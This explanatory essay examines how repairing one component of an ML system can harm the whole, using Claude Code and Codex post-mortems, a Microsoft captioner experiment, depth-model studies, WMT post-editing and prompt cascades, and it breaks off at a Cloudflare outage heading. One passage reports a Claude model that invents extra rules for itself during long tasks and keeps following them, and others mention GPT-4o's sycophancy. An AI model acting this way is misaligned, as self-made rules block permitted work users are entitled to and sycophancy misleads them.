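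On 26 March Anthropic made a change to Claude Code that was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, the program deleted reasoning again at every later turn, and Claude Code carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The deletions also kept the program from reusing its cache, a store of text the model has already processed, and Anthropic believes that this used up some customers' allowances faster. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests. An unrelated change to the display of reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, which made it hard to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

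The last change was a line in the system prompt that limited the text between steps to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic released it on 16 April after several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. During the investigation, engineers used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One test showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic wrote that the line had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, and withdrew it on 20 April.

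Willison (2026) concluded that the fault lay in the harness, the software around the models, and not in the models. That is clearly right about the caching bug but only partly right about the prompt line. Anyone can read and delete that line, but the damage came from how a trained model responds to several instructions at once, which no one could have learned from reading the prompt.

OpenAI's coding tool had drawn similar complaints a few months earlier. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported for the Codex team that a dedicated search had found smaller causes but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and accuracy fell each time the program summarized a long conversation to save space. A bug in the software that constrains the model's output made some answers switch language mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

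The search seems to have missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer John Zachary Fitch writes that a security step OpenAI shipped on 1 October 2025 changed the settings Codex passed to programs it started, and that some of those programs then silently fell back to a different way of working. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed the next day.

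### What the developers could isolate

| Problem | Where it arose | Days from release to remedy | What developers isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Training | 4 | The update as a whole |
| Goblins | Training | Several months | One reward signal |
| Claude: wrong servers | Serving software | 30 | A routing rule |
| Claude: stray characters | Serving software | 8 | One setting |
| Claude: lost tokens | Serving software | About 10 for one model, 17 for another | One operation |
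| Claude Code: less reasoning | Product setting | 34 | One default |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Product software | 15 | One bug |
| Claude Code: length limits | System prompt | 4 | One line |
| Codex: changed settings | Product software | 100 | One start-up step |

Faults in the trained models took no longer to fix than faults in the surrounding software. OpenAI dealt with the sycophancy in days because it could restore an old model without diagnosing the problem, while the Codex fault, which was in ordinary code, lasted more than three months. But once developers understood a fault in the serving or product software, they changed one piece and kept the rest. In GPT-4o, all the changes affected the same set of weights, so OpenAI could only discard the update or train again. These cases may also make diagnosis look easier than it is, since a company is more likely to publish a post-mortem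 when it has found a cause.

A later dispute over Claude shows the difference within one product. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic secretly restricted some requests about language-model research after launching its Fable 5 model, then withdrew this mechanism after two days. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic manager, attributed other complaints to excess caution. He said that during long tasks the model makes up extra rules for itself and keeps following them after they have stopped being useful. Anthropic is working on a correction for future models but gave no date. For now, it advises users to ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones. This explanation comes from a manager, not a published investigation, but Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* also lists "caution that builds up" among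 the model's behaviours.

### Changes to the release process

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations. The Codex team moved all OpenAI staff to the setup that customers use and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off, and planned to remove 80 more.

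In September 2025 Anthropic promised tests that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Its internal checks still missed the Claude Code faults of the following spring. Anthropic then promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to release changes that might reduce quality gradually, and to run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to the system prompt.

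Anthropic also said that it would continue the ablations. Removing one line at a time is a good way to find a single harmful instruction, but it is less reliable when several interact. In the example with three new reward signals, removing any one of them makes the candid answer win again, so ablations would identify each signal as the cause. Testing a 20-line prompt this way takes 20 tests, and checking every pair of lines takes another 190.

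## Microsoft's image captioner: what happened when single components were repaired

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tested a Microsoft program that writes captions for photographs. They replaced one component's output with a better version, left the other components unchanged, and paid people to judge the new captions. This is the reverse of an ablation, and it comes close to a direct test of whether components can be corrected independently. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published the paper in February 2017.

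### Three learned components in a row

The captioner passes each image through three learned components. Its builders trained them separately on MSCOCO, a public collection of 160,000 images, each with five human-written captions.

The visual detector turns the image into a list of words, each with a score for how well it fits. It can use only the 1,000 most common words in the training captions. The language model, a much simpler kind than those behind chatbots, receives this list but not the image, and produces the 500 most likely sentences it can make from the words. The caption reranker then picks one by comparing the sentences with the image and considering some other features.

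The captioner is divided into steps, as in a flowchart, which Parnas advised against. But the interfaces between the steps are unusually clear because anyone can read a list of words or a sentence and say what is wrong with it, and the experiment depended on this.

### Repairing a component by hand

Building a better detector could take months, and nobody would know beforehand whether the captions would improve. Nushi and colleagues instead hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to correct what a component produced. The procedure had four steps:

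1. Workers rated the captions that the existing system wrote for 1,000 random images from MSCOCO's validation set. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it 4 or 5 out of 5.
2. Other workers corrected one component's output. For the detector, they saw the image with the listed nouns, removed the wrong ones and added any that were missing.
3. The program passed the corrected output to the remaining components, which ran exactly as before.
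4. Workers rated the new captions.

When workers repaired several components in one run, they worked through them in order, so the language model received the corrected words before anyone corrected its sentences.

The detector had two repairs, one to its nouns (objects) and one to its verbs (activities). The language model also had two. In one, workers removed sentences that described unlikely situations, such as a cat playing a video game, and in the other they removed sentences that read badly. They worked without seeing the image, because the language model doesn't use it either, and checked only sentences that had reached the reranker's top ten. To repair the reranker, workers looked at the image and chose the best of those ten captions. Running every repair on the 1,000 images cost at most $1,850.

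### What each repair was worth

| Repair | Captions rated satisfactory |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector: objects | 69.1% |
| Detector: activities | 57.1% |
| Detector: both | 68.0% |
| Language model: unlikely sentences removed | 58.5% |
| Language model: badly written sentences removed | 59.2% |
| Language model: both | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but repairing the reranker helped more. The reranker has the advantage of running last, so no later component can spoil its choice. But it can only choose from the ten captions it receives, and for 19.2% of the images most workers found none of them suitable. The full set of repairs did better than that limit would allow, so the repairs to the earlier components had probably put better captions in the list.

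Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse. The 0.7-point drop is seven images in a thousand and could be chance, but the average rating for language also fell, from 4.51 to 4.43, as did an automatic score that compares captions with human ones, from 0.974 to 0.948. Correcting objects and activities together also gave fewer good captions than correcting objects alone. Nushi and colleagues traced this to the language model, which could not always build a sensible sentence around the right verb and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

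The rest of the table is fairly good news for modularity. Repairing the components one at a time gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, which add up to 27.5, and repairing all three gained 29.1, so on average the components behaved almost as if they were independent. The system was far from an improvement deadlock, in which every single repair makes the captions worse. Despite the average gain, repairs to the detector slightly worsened the captions that had been satisfactory at the start. People supplied the corrections, so the gains are probably larger than a newly trained component would achieve.

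### Why blame is hard to assign

One caption in the study mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector listed "blender" with a middling score of 0.57, the language model wrote an odd sentence that included it, and the reranker picked that sentence despite the low score. Any of the three could have prevented the mistake. The system's records show what each one did, but not which one should have caught it.

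In another image, a teddy bear wore glasses and the detector wrongly listed "computer". Removing that word made the caption worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a sentence about a person instead. An engineer who saw only the scores would blame the correction, even though it was right.

Blame is even harder to assign when engineers have tuned one component to compensate for another's errors. Suppose the detector lists "computer" for 100 photographs, but only 20 of them show one, so an engineer sets the reranker to reject any caption that mentions a computer. The system now gets 80 of the 100 right. Repairing only the detector leaves the score at 80, because the reranker still rejects the 20 correct mentions. Removing only the rule lowers the score to 20. Making both changes raises it to 100. An engineer who tested the changes separately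 would conclude that the detector's fault did no harm and that the rule was essential.

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) reports a similar result with perfect components. Alzahrani built an investment program and an artificial market whose good and bad periods were hidden from the program but known to him. One component guessed the current period, and another, the generator, used that guess to produce possible future returns. Replacing the guess with the truth made no measurable difference to performance. But the generator reproduced only 29% of the true gap in average returns between good periods and crises, so it was discarding most of the information it received. Alzahrani therefore labels a repair that has no effect "unresolved" whenever a later component could be hiding its benefit. Some of his repairs to the generator also worked better together than alone, though he bases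 that on six simulated runs.

Repairing only the captioner's language model gained 1.5 points. Nushi and colleagues explain that most captions with bad language had other problems too. They don't report repairing two components at once, so it is unclear how much a better language model would help once the detector was fixed.

### Better parts that still do damage after retraining

None of these experiments retrained the later components after a repair. In the restaurant example, retraining the delivery model once was enough to make the corrected map useful. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, asked whether that always works and found that it does not. They call a change a self-defeating improvement if one model gets better on its own test while a model that uses its output gets worse, even after retraining on the new output. If G′ is the retrained user of the output, then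 in a chain of two models

Q(F′, G′) < Q(F, G)

To explain how this can happen, they split the second model's avoidable error into three parts:

avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error is the error that even an ideal second model would make with the first model's output. It can rise if the first model is improved on a test that doesn't measure the information the second model uses. An image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which would make its output useless to a second model that identifies breeds.

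Approximation error arises when the second model is too simple to express the best rule. For example, if it can only separate two groups with a straight line, more accurate positions from the first model may leave groups that only a curve can separate. Estimation error arises when there is too little training data. Improving the first model may make the best rule more complicated, so that the old number of examples is no longer enough to learn it.

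A further problem appears when a model depends on more than one other model. The majority vote among three models, where one came to copy another, lost accuracy this way. Errors can also cancel. Suppose one model estimates when a courier leaves and another when she arrives, and both read the same erratic clock. Both are wrong by the same amount, so subtracting one time from the other gives the exact journey time. If an engineer connects the first model to an accurate clock, its departure times become correct, but the journey times become wrong by the old clock's error. Retraining can't fix this, because that error varies and the inputs no longer contain any information about it.

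### Depth, cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on the kind of system a self-driving car might use. A depth model compares pictures from two side-by-side cameras and estimates each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the pictures. Distant points shift less. Ordinary code turns the disparities into a cloud of points in space, and separately trained models find cars and pedestrians in it.

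They trained two depth models on road scenes from KITTI, a standard data set. The old one was trained to reduce errors in distance, and the new one to reduce errors in disparity. The test measured disparity, so the new model did better, with an average error of 1.21 against 1.28. They then retrained the detectors on each model's output, using two designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with missed objects and false alarms. Its last column shows the result with true depths.

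| Detector | Old depth model | New depth model | True depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Both car detectors lost about a point. Wu and colleagues attribute this to upstream error, because the new model improved at close range but got worse on distant points, and most cars are fairly far away.

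Pedestrian detection should have improved, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres. Instead, one detector's score fell by almost seven points, while the other did no better on this measure and worse in a view from above. The likely cause was that the training data also included distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only, Point-RCNN scored 34.2 with the new depth model and 30.5 with the old one, and Frustum PointNet scored 46.1 with the new model and 44.1 with the old.

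Simple retraining had failed, but with retraining on better-chosen data, the improved depth model could help the detectors. Compared with the original system, Frustum PointNet rose from 43.0 to 46.1, while Point-RCNN ended at 34.2, no better than its original 34.4. Someone also had to work out why the detectors had got worse before choosing the data.

A fair objection is that the new depth model was better only by a measure that mattered little to the car detector. The old one would probably have won if scored on distance, which would explain the puzzle. The problem would then lie at the interface, where somebody chose a test for the depth model that didn't reflect what its users needed. The evidence from the car detectors is also thin, because the losses are small and the tables give no margins of error. True depths raised every detector's score by 19 to 28 points, so a large enough improvement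 helped every detector, whereas a small one that moved errors from one place to another could do harm.

Training a single language model may involve a similar problem. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining does not always give a better model after fine-tuning.

### What Microsoft's engineers reported

Microsoft's engineers described similar trouble in Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*. The researchers interviewed 14 people, most in senior positions, and sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of the company's AI mailing lists, of whom 551 (about 13%) replied.

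Amershi and colleagues concluded that learned models are harder to keep separate as modules than ordinary code, for two reasons. First, engineers cannot simply extend a model. For example, a model of English and a model for ordering pizza may not work together unless engineers train them together. Second, models affect each other's results even when their code is separate, so teams that build them separately still have to cooperate closely. Improving one part can lower the quality of the whole because the rest is tuned to the old version, an effect the researchers call non-monotonic error propagation. An updated model can also make mistakes the old one did not, and engineers can count these with a compatibility score.

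The passage supports entanglement less strongly than the size of the survey suggests, because it is the researchers' own synthesis and they do not report how many engineers had seen an improvement backfire. Nushi and Kamar worked on both this study and the captioner experiment, and the paper cites that experiment when it discusses entanglement, so the two sources are not independent.

In the survey, the most experienced third of respondents complained about integrating AI into larger systems 62% less often than the least experienced third, but they complained far more about evaluating, updating and deploying models. Amershi and colleagues suggest that experienced people get the harder jobs. Some engineers reported that dividing a system of several models into conventional layers made errors easier to find, as Drexler would predict. Other teams tested several changes together, which is sensible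 if they expect the changes to interact.

### Repairs that carried through

Components that pass plain text to each other can be easier to improve separately. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied which language model to use at each step of a pipeline. They found that improving one module while the others stay fixed often improves the whole pipeline. Choosing a model for each module raised accuracy by 5% to 70% compared with using one model throughout.

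In one test, the first module has to find a particular question in a table and the second has to answer it. The questions involve comparing 10.9 with 10.11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right question but got the comparison wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro got the comparison right but picked the wrong question. With Claude finding the question and Gemini answering it, the system made no mistakes. This system is easy to improve because there is only one right question to pass on, so a better first module cannot make the second perform worse.

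Even here, a search that changed one module at a time and looked only at the final score got stuck and did badly, because replacing one module can leave the final answer wrong while the other still fails. Chen and colleagues avoided this by asking a language model to judge each module's own output. They acknowledge that their theory needs conditions that do not always hold, including that the best model for one module never depends on the choices made for the others. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) is more pessimistic, concluding from three case studies that engineers cannot tune each choice in isolation.

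Better perception can also improve driving decisions in self-driving systems, at least when the whole system trains together. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained three planners, the networks that choose a car's path, so that their internal picture of the road resembled that of a strong pre-trained vision model. All three drove better in simulation, by 5.4, 7.4 and 10.9 points on a scale of 100. Copying an untrained vision model instead made the two planners they tested this way slightly worse, so the gain came from the quality of the vision model. The gain depended on which vision model they copied, and the planner that gained most did worse on one measure of comfort. Because training changed the vision and planning parts together, the study provides little evidence about replacing one of them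 alone.

In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) replaced a driving system's perception model but kept its planner fixed. They trained a small adapter to convert the new model's internal signals into the form the planner had learned to use. In the hardest case, where the two perception models had learned from different driving data, the system kept more than 91% of its original driving score. Training the adapter took 0.91 hours, compared with 22.18 hours for the usual adaptation. This repair takes much less time than retraining the planner, but the adapter is meant to restore the old driving, so it doesn't teach the planner to use the new perception model's improvements.

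## Machine-translation post-editing: models trained to correct another model's output

The adapter in that driving system is a small model that converts the output of a larger one. Engineers also add small models to change another model's answers when they have a model for problem A but need to solve a slightly different problem A′. The second model takes the first one's output and learns a small correction. Sculley and colleagues call a stack of such models a correction cascade. They grant that it is a fast solution, but the second model depends on the first, which makes later improvements to the first much harder to analyze. Each further correction adds to the difficulty. Eventually the stack can reach an improvement deadlock, in which making any single component more accurate makes the whole system worse.

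"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" gives no actual case in its passage on correction cascades. The arithmetic of a cascade is easy to work through, though, and machine-translation researchers have been measuring models that correct other models since 2015.

### How a stack of corrections gets stuck

Suppose the restaurant starts delivering across the river. Its model learned from deliveries in town, so it predicts 30 minutes for the new ones when they take 40. The restaurant leaves that model unchanged and trains a second one on the first few dozen deliveries across the river. The second model learns to add 10 minutes to the first one's predictions. Town deliveries are problem A, and deliveries across the river are problem A′.

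Later an engineer repairs the first model so that it predicts 40 for these deliveries, and its squared error on them (the square of the difference between estimate and truth) falls from 100 to 0. The correction model still adds 10, so the system now predicts 50, and the system's squared error rises from 0 to 100. The estimates stay wrong until the restaurant refits the correction model to the repaired model's output and it learns to add nothing.

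The corrected map caused the same kind of damage, but there the compensation was accidental. A correction model exists only to compensate for the errors of the model beneath it, so almost any improvement to that model will make the correction model out of date.

With a third model, the order of repairs matters. Suppose the restaurant had trained its correction during roadworks on the bridge, when the first model's estimates were 12 minutes too low, so the correction learned to add 12. After the roadworks, the system's estimates were 2 minutes too high, and someone trained a third model to subtract 2 from them.

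| What the engineers do | First model predicts | Second model adds | Third model adds | System predicts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 12 | −2 | 40 | 0 |
| Repair only the first model | 40 | 12 | −2 | 50 | 100 |
| Repair only the second model | 30 | 10 | −2 | 38 | 4 |
| Repair the first, refit the second | 40 | 0 | −2 | 38 | 4 |
| Repair the first, refit the second, then the third | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
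| Repair the first, refit the third | 40 | 12 | −12 | 40 | 0 |
| Repair the first, refit the third, then the second | 40 | 0 | −12 | 28 | 144 |

This stack is in an improvement deadlock. Repairing either of the lower models alone makes the estimates worse, and the third model has nothing left to improve. The engineers can fix this by repairing the first model and then refitting the others in order, so that each learns from the final version of the one below.

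Refitting the third model first restores the right estimates in one step, but the second model then adds 12 minutes that the third takes away again. If anyone later refits the second model, the squared error rises to 144, and the third needs another refit. A team in a hurry will probably stop after the first refit, which leaves the stack harder to repair than before. Refitting does eventually fix this problem, but it did not fix every self-defeating improvement that Wu and colleagues found.

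### A contest in correcting translations

Translation agencies often pay people to correct a program's first draft. Chatterjee (2019) explains in *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* that these corrections are repetitive because a translation program usually makes the same mistake when given the same input. Automatic post-editing trains a second model to make the corrections. Each training example contains the original sentence, the machine's translation, and a person's corrected version of that translation. The model receives the first two and learns to produce the third.

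WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, began a contest in automatic post-editing in 2015. Each year the organizers give the teams a set of triplets, each made up of a source sentence, its machine translation and a human correction of that translation. The teams train correctors on these triplets and run them on new output from the same translation program. They know nothing about how that program works.

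The contest scores a text by its translation edit rate (TER), the number of words someone would have to insert, delete, replace or move to turn the text into a reference version, per 100 words of the reference. A lower score is better. The reference is a human editor's corrected version of the same machine translation, so the aim, according to *CUNI System for WMT16 Automatic Post-Editing and Multimodal Translation Tasks* (2016), is more to simulate manual post-editing than to reproduce an independent translation. WMT compares every corrector's score with a "do-nothing" baseline, the score of the untouched translations.

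*Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Bhattacharyya, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) lists the results of the first eight rounds. A minus sign in the last column means that even the best corrector made the translations worse.

| Year | Languages and subject | Translator | TER of untouched translations | Reduction by the best corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | English–Spanish, news | Phrase-based | 23.84 | −0.31 |
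| 2016 | English–German, computing | Phrase-based | 24.76 | 3.24 |
| 2017 | English–German, computing | Phrase-based | 24.48 | 4.88 |
| 2017 | German–English, medicine | Phrase-based | 15.55 | 0.26 |
| 2018 | English–German, computing | Phrase-based | 24.24 | 6.24 |
| 2018 | English–German, computing | Neural | 16.84 | 0.38 |
| 2019 | English–German, computing | Neural | 16.84 | 0.78 |
| 2019 | English–Russian, computing | Neural | 16.16 | −0.43 |
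| 2020 | English–German, Wikipedia | Neural | 31.56 | 11.35 |
| 2020 | English–Chinese, Wikipedia | Neural | 59.49 | 12.13 |
| 2021 | English–German, Wikipedia | Neural | 18.05 | 0.77 |
| 2022 | English–Marathi, mixed | Neural | 20.28 | 3.49 |

The 2023 task used Marathi again. No official entry beat the untouched translations, which scored 26.6, although one late entry did. For 2024, WMT prepared tests in Hindi and Tamil and kept the untouched translations as the baseline.

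### Better translators left less to correct

A phrase-based translator assembles a sentence from stored translations of short phrases, while a neural translator uses one large neural network. The contest's correctors got better at correcting phrase-based translations. From 2016 to 2018, the best reduction on English–German translations of computing texts rose from 3.24 to 6.24 points, while the quality of the uncorrected translations stayed nearly the same. In 2018 the organizers also gave the correctors a neural translator's output on the same kind of text. The corrector from Microsoft and the University of Edinburgh, which achieved the 6.24-point reduction on phrase-based translations, achieved a reduction of only 0.34 points on the neural ones.

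Chatterjee, Negri and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*, suggest that correctors improved neural translations less than phrase-based ones because the neural translations were better to begin with and the teams had less than half as many human corrections to train on. The quality of the translations seems to matter more than the type of translator. In 2017, correctors achieved almost nothing with a phrase-based translator whose output was already good. In 2020, they made their largest gains with neural translators that nobody had adapted to the subject. In 2021, again on English Wikipedia text translated into German, the uncorrected translations were much better and the best reduction in translation edit rate was 0.77 points.

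Across all rounds in the table, the correlation between the starting TER and the best reduction is just above 0.83. It falls to about 0.70 without the two 2020 tests, and the 2015 and 2023 rounds do not fit the pattern well, so starting quality is a good but incomplete guide to how much a corrector can improve a translation. None of the translation systems in the table was a general-purpose language model. If such a model translates better than earlier systems, the pattern suggests that a corrector will have less to fix.

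Part of the 2020 gains came from other translators. The winning team, from Huawei, started from a model it had pre-trained to translate news, and also gave it Google Translate's version of each sentence. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Freitag and colleagues, 2020) reports that the next team in German finished 6.78 points behind, with a reduction of 4.57. That reduction is still large, but it is probably closer to what a corrector achieves by learning one translator's mistakes.

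The two tests of 2018 allow a rough comparison between correcting an old model and replacing it. The phrase-based translations scored 18.0 after the best corrector had edited them, while the neural translations scored 16.84 uncorrected (lower is better). The test sets were not identical, but switching to a better translator apparently improved the output more than three years of progress in correcting the old one.

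### Over-correction

A corrector usually rewrites the whole sentence, so it can change parts that were already right. Researchers call this over-correction. Chatterjee's thesis gives an example from a computing text, where the English sentence was "All values, even primitive values, are objects." The translator used a German idiom that needs a different opening, and the human editor kept the idiom and repaired the opening. This took four edits. The editor's version has 13 words, counting punctuation marks, so the untouched translation has a TER (edits per 100 words of the editor's version) of 31. The corrector replaced the idiom with the plain verb "sind" ("are"), and its sentence needs eight edits to match the editor's, for a TER of 62.

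The corrector's sentence, "Alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, sind Objekte", is correct German, unlike the translator's, although Chatterjee writes that the corrector introduced more errors. TER penalized the sentence for differing from the editor's version. In 2018, Chatterjee and colleagues tested for this effect by also accepting matches with an independent translation. This improved the best corrector's score on the phrase-based text by 0.97 points and the untouched text's score by 0.48, which suggests that some of the penalized changes were acceptable. The test was inconclusive for the neural text.

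Much of the harm is real, however. In 2018 human judges gave the untouched neural translations 90.2 out of 100 and the best corrector's versions 91.1, a difference that could be chance. For the phrase-based translations the same judges saw a rise from 75.9 to 93.3. The contest also records how many sentences each corrector changed, and how many of those moved closer to the editor's version or further from it:

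| Test | Sentences already perfect | Sentences the average corrector changed | Changes for the better | Changes for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, phrase-based | 15% | 75% | 55% | 28% |
| 2018, neural | 25% | 33% | 34% | 48% |
| 2019, English–German | 25% | 24% | 46% | 35% |
| 2019, English–Russian | 61% | 12% | 24% | 55% |
| 2020, English–German | At most 7% | 69% | 58% | 24% |
| 2020, English–Chinese | Under 1% | 98% | 63% | 25% |

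The remaining changes did not affect the TER. Over-correction is worst when the original translation has few errors, because changing a perfect sentence can only raise its TER. In English–Russian, where the texts were mostly short items such as menu commands, more than half of the changes made the translation worse. Chatterjee, Federmann and colleagues (2019), in *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*, named over-correction as the main open problem.

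Most remedies make the corrector more cautious. In 2019 the company Unbabel penalized its corrector for straying from its input and came first in English–German. Other teams add a quality estimator, a model that predicts how good a translation is without a human version to compare it with. In 2022 a team at IIT Bombay used one to choose between the original translation and the corrected one. *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin* (Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya, 2025) uses estimates for single words while the corrector is writing. This lowered TER by 0.65 points in German, 1.86 in Hindi and 1.44 in Marathi, compared with the same correctors without estimates.

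These remedies work, but a quality estimator adds another learned component. The IIT Bombay system stacks three models, like the restaurant's. Its last model can select the uncorrected translation, which limits the damage from an outdated corrector as long as the estimator still rates the new translations accurately.

### When the translator changes

In the WMT contest, the test translations came from the same program that produced the training data. The contest therefore measures how well a corrector works on the model it was trained to correct. It doesn't test what happens when someone later improves that model, the change that causes trouble in a correction cascade.

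The closest thing to such a test is a 2018 entry from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The team trained one corrector for both translators and labelled each sentence with the type of program that had produced it. On the phrase-based text, the corrector's output was about as good as the uncorrected text. On the neural text, its main version changed 448 of the 1,023 sentences, improving 50 and making 342 worse, which raised the TER from 16.84 to 18.86. This would be expected if the corrector applied what it had learned from a weak translator's errors to a strong translator's output. But the model had seen neural translations in training, and it was one of the weakest entries on phrase-based text, so the result may only show that it was a poor corrector.

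Some evidence, however, suggests that part of what a corrector learns from one translation system's mistakes carries over to another's. In 2018, nearly all the teams added millions of artificial triplets to their training data, using existing human translations in place of editors' corrections of another system's output. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute part of the gains on phrase-based text to these triplets, though they had too few comparisons to be sure.

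Retraining a corrector is expensive because people must produce the real triplets. When the contest moved to a neural translator in 2018, the organizers supplied 13,442 new training triplets, and the Marathi round used 18,000. An agency with years of corrections from successive versions of a translator cannot simply pool them. Chatterjee warns that mixing them makes the error patterns more complex and harder to learn, and that a correction rule applied in the wrong context can damage a good translation.

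### When a correction is worth its cost

The case for a corrector is clearest when users cannot retrain the translation model. Small translation agencies often depend on Google's or Bing's translator and cannot alter it, but a corrector lets them adapt the output to a client's terminology or a translator's personal style. According to Chatterjee, eBay also used a corrector to improve its translated product titles, and the translation company Systran ran one on the output of its own rule-based translator.

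A shortage of data is another good reason to train a corrector. The translator in the Marathi round had learned from 49 million sentence pairs, 4.5 million of them English–Marathi. The organizers had 18,000 human corrections, plus 2 million artificial ones. The human corrections were far too few to train a translator, but they helped a corrector lower the TER by 3.49 points. The system's expected life also matters, because the dependency may never cause a problem if the company retires the system before anyone improves the base model.

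Sculley and colleagues suggest two alternatives. One is to teach the original model the new cases by adding features that tell them apart. For the restaurant this means one more feature:

minutes = 10 + 3 × distance + 5 × rain + 10 × river

where river is 1 for deliveries across the bridge and 0 otherwise. The next repair then needs a single refit, and there is no order to get wrong. In translation, the equivalent is to adapt the translator itself to the subject. The organizers had done this for the neural English–German translator of 2018 and 2019, and correctors could then remove less than one point of TER. They had not done it for the neural translators of 2020, when the best correctors removed more than eleven. The texts differed too, so the comparison is loose. Adapting a translator does not always leave so little to correct, since the organizers had also adapted the phrase-based translator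 of 2018, and the best corrector still took 6.24 points off its output. But a company that can adapt a good neural translator probably has little need of a corrector.

The other option is to build a separate model for A′, so that nothing the restaurant does to the town model can affect the estimates across the river. This takes more data, because the separate model has to learn the effect of distance and rain again from a few dozen deliveries, whereas the correction model had to learn only one number.

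A team that chooses a correction model can reduce the risk by repeating the WMT contest's comparison of corrected and uncorrected translations whenever the base model changes. WMT's test sets contain between 1,000 and 2,000 sentences, so this check needs far fewer human corrections than training a new corrector. If the corrected text is worse than the uncorrected text, the team can switch the corrector off. This works for the last model in a stack, but a model in the middle is harder to remove because later models were trained on its output.

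### Corrections piled up in a prompt

Developers who build on language models patch unwanted behaviour by adding instructions to the system prompt, and rarely train a second model to correct it. In *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) compare the result with correction cascades and call it a prompt cascade. Teams add one local instruction after another, such as "be polite," "do not promise refunds" or "respond in JSON" (a strict format that other programs can read), until the prompt becomes hard to edit safely. The article presents this as an observation and doesn't count prompts, compare teams or measure the effort of editing.

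The comparison holds in one important respect, since an instruction can compensate for a particular model's habit. Suppose a company's chatbot rarely apologizes, so a developer adds an instruction to apologize for any inconvenience. The next model apologizes without being told, and customers get two apologies. The new model is better, but the answers are worse until someone finds and deletes the old instruction. Hydari and colleagues separately describe the general risk as dependency drift, in which a prompt that worked reliably may produce different results after a supplier updates the model.

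Prompt instructions also differ from trained corrections, and some of the differences favour the prompt. Anyone can read an instruction and delete it in seconds, which is impossible with a trained correction. But a correction cascade has layers, so engineers know to refit it from the bottom up, whereas all the instructions in a prompt reach the model together, so a team has to test the whole prompt again after each edit. Anthropic's length limits for Claude Code are one measured case of instructions that interact badly, even though Anthropic has far more capacity for testing than most companies.

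Hydari and colleagues recommend moving some constraints out of the prompt into fixed data formats, policy services or checks in ordinary code, and splitting the rest into smaller prompts with explicit tests, instead of answering each problem with more prompting. The smaller prompts resemble the separate model for A′. The checks in code go further, because a program that rejects badly formed JSON works the same way whichever model wrote the answer. A developer can write such checks for JSON and probably for some promises of refunds, but politeness will have to stay in the prompt, because nobody can write a reliable rule for it.

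## Cloudflare's November 2025 outage: a database change that broke a bot detector's inputs

A check in ordinary code only helps if the program handles a failed check sensibly. Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages faster and filtering out attacks. On 18 November 2025, its software checked a file of inputs for a machine-learning component, found the file too large and crashed. Websites that depended on Cloudflare showed error pages, on and off at first, for about three hours. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained the failure the same day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) and called it the company's worst outage since 2019. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), from Cisco's monitoring service ThousandEyes, independently confirms that the outage was global.

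The machine-learning model in Cloudflare's Bot Management product gives every request a bot score, which estimates whether a program or a person sent it. Customers can write rules that block visitors according to the score. A feature file lists the request traits that the model uses. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

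### How the file grew

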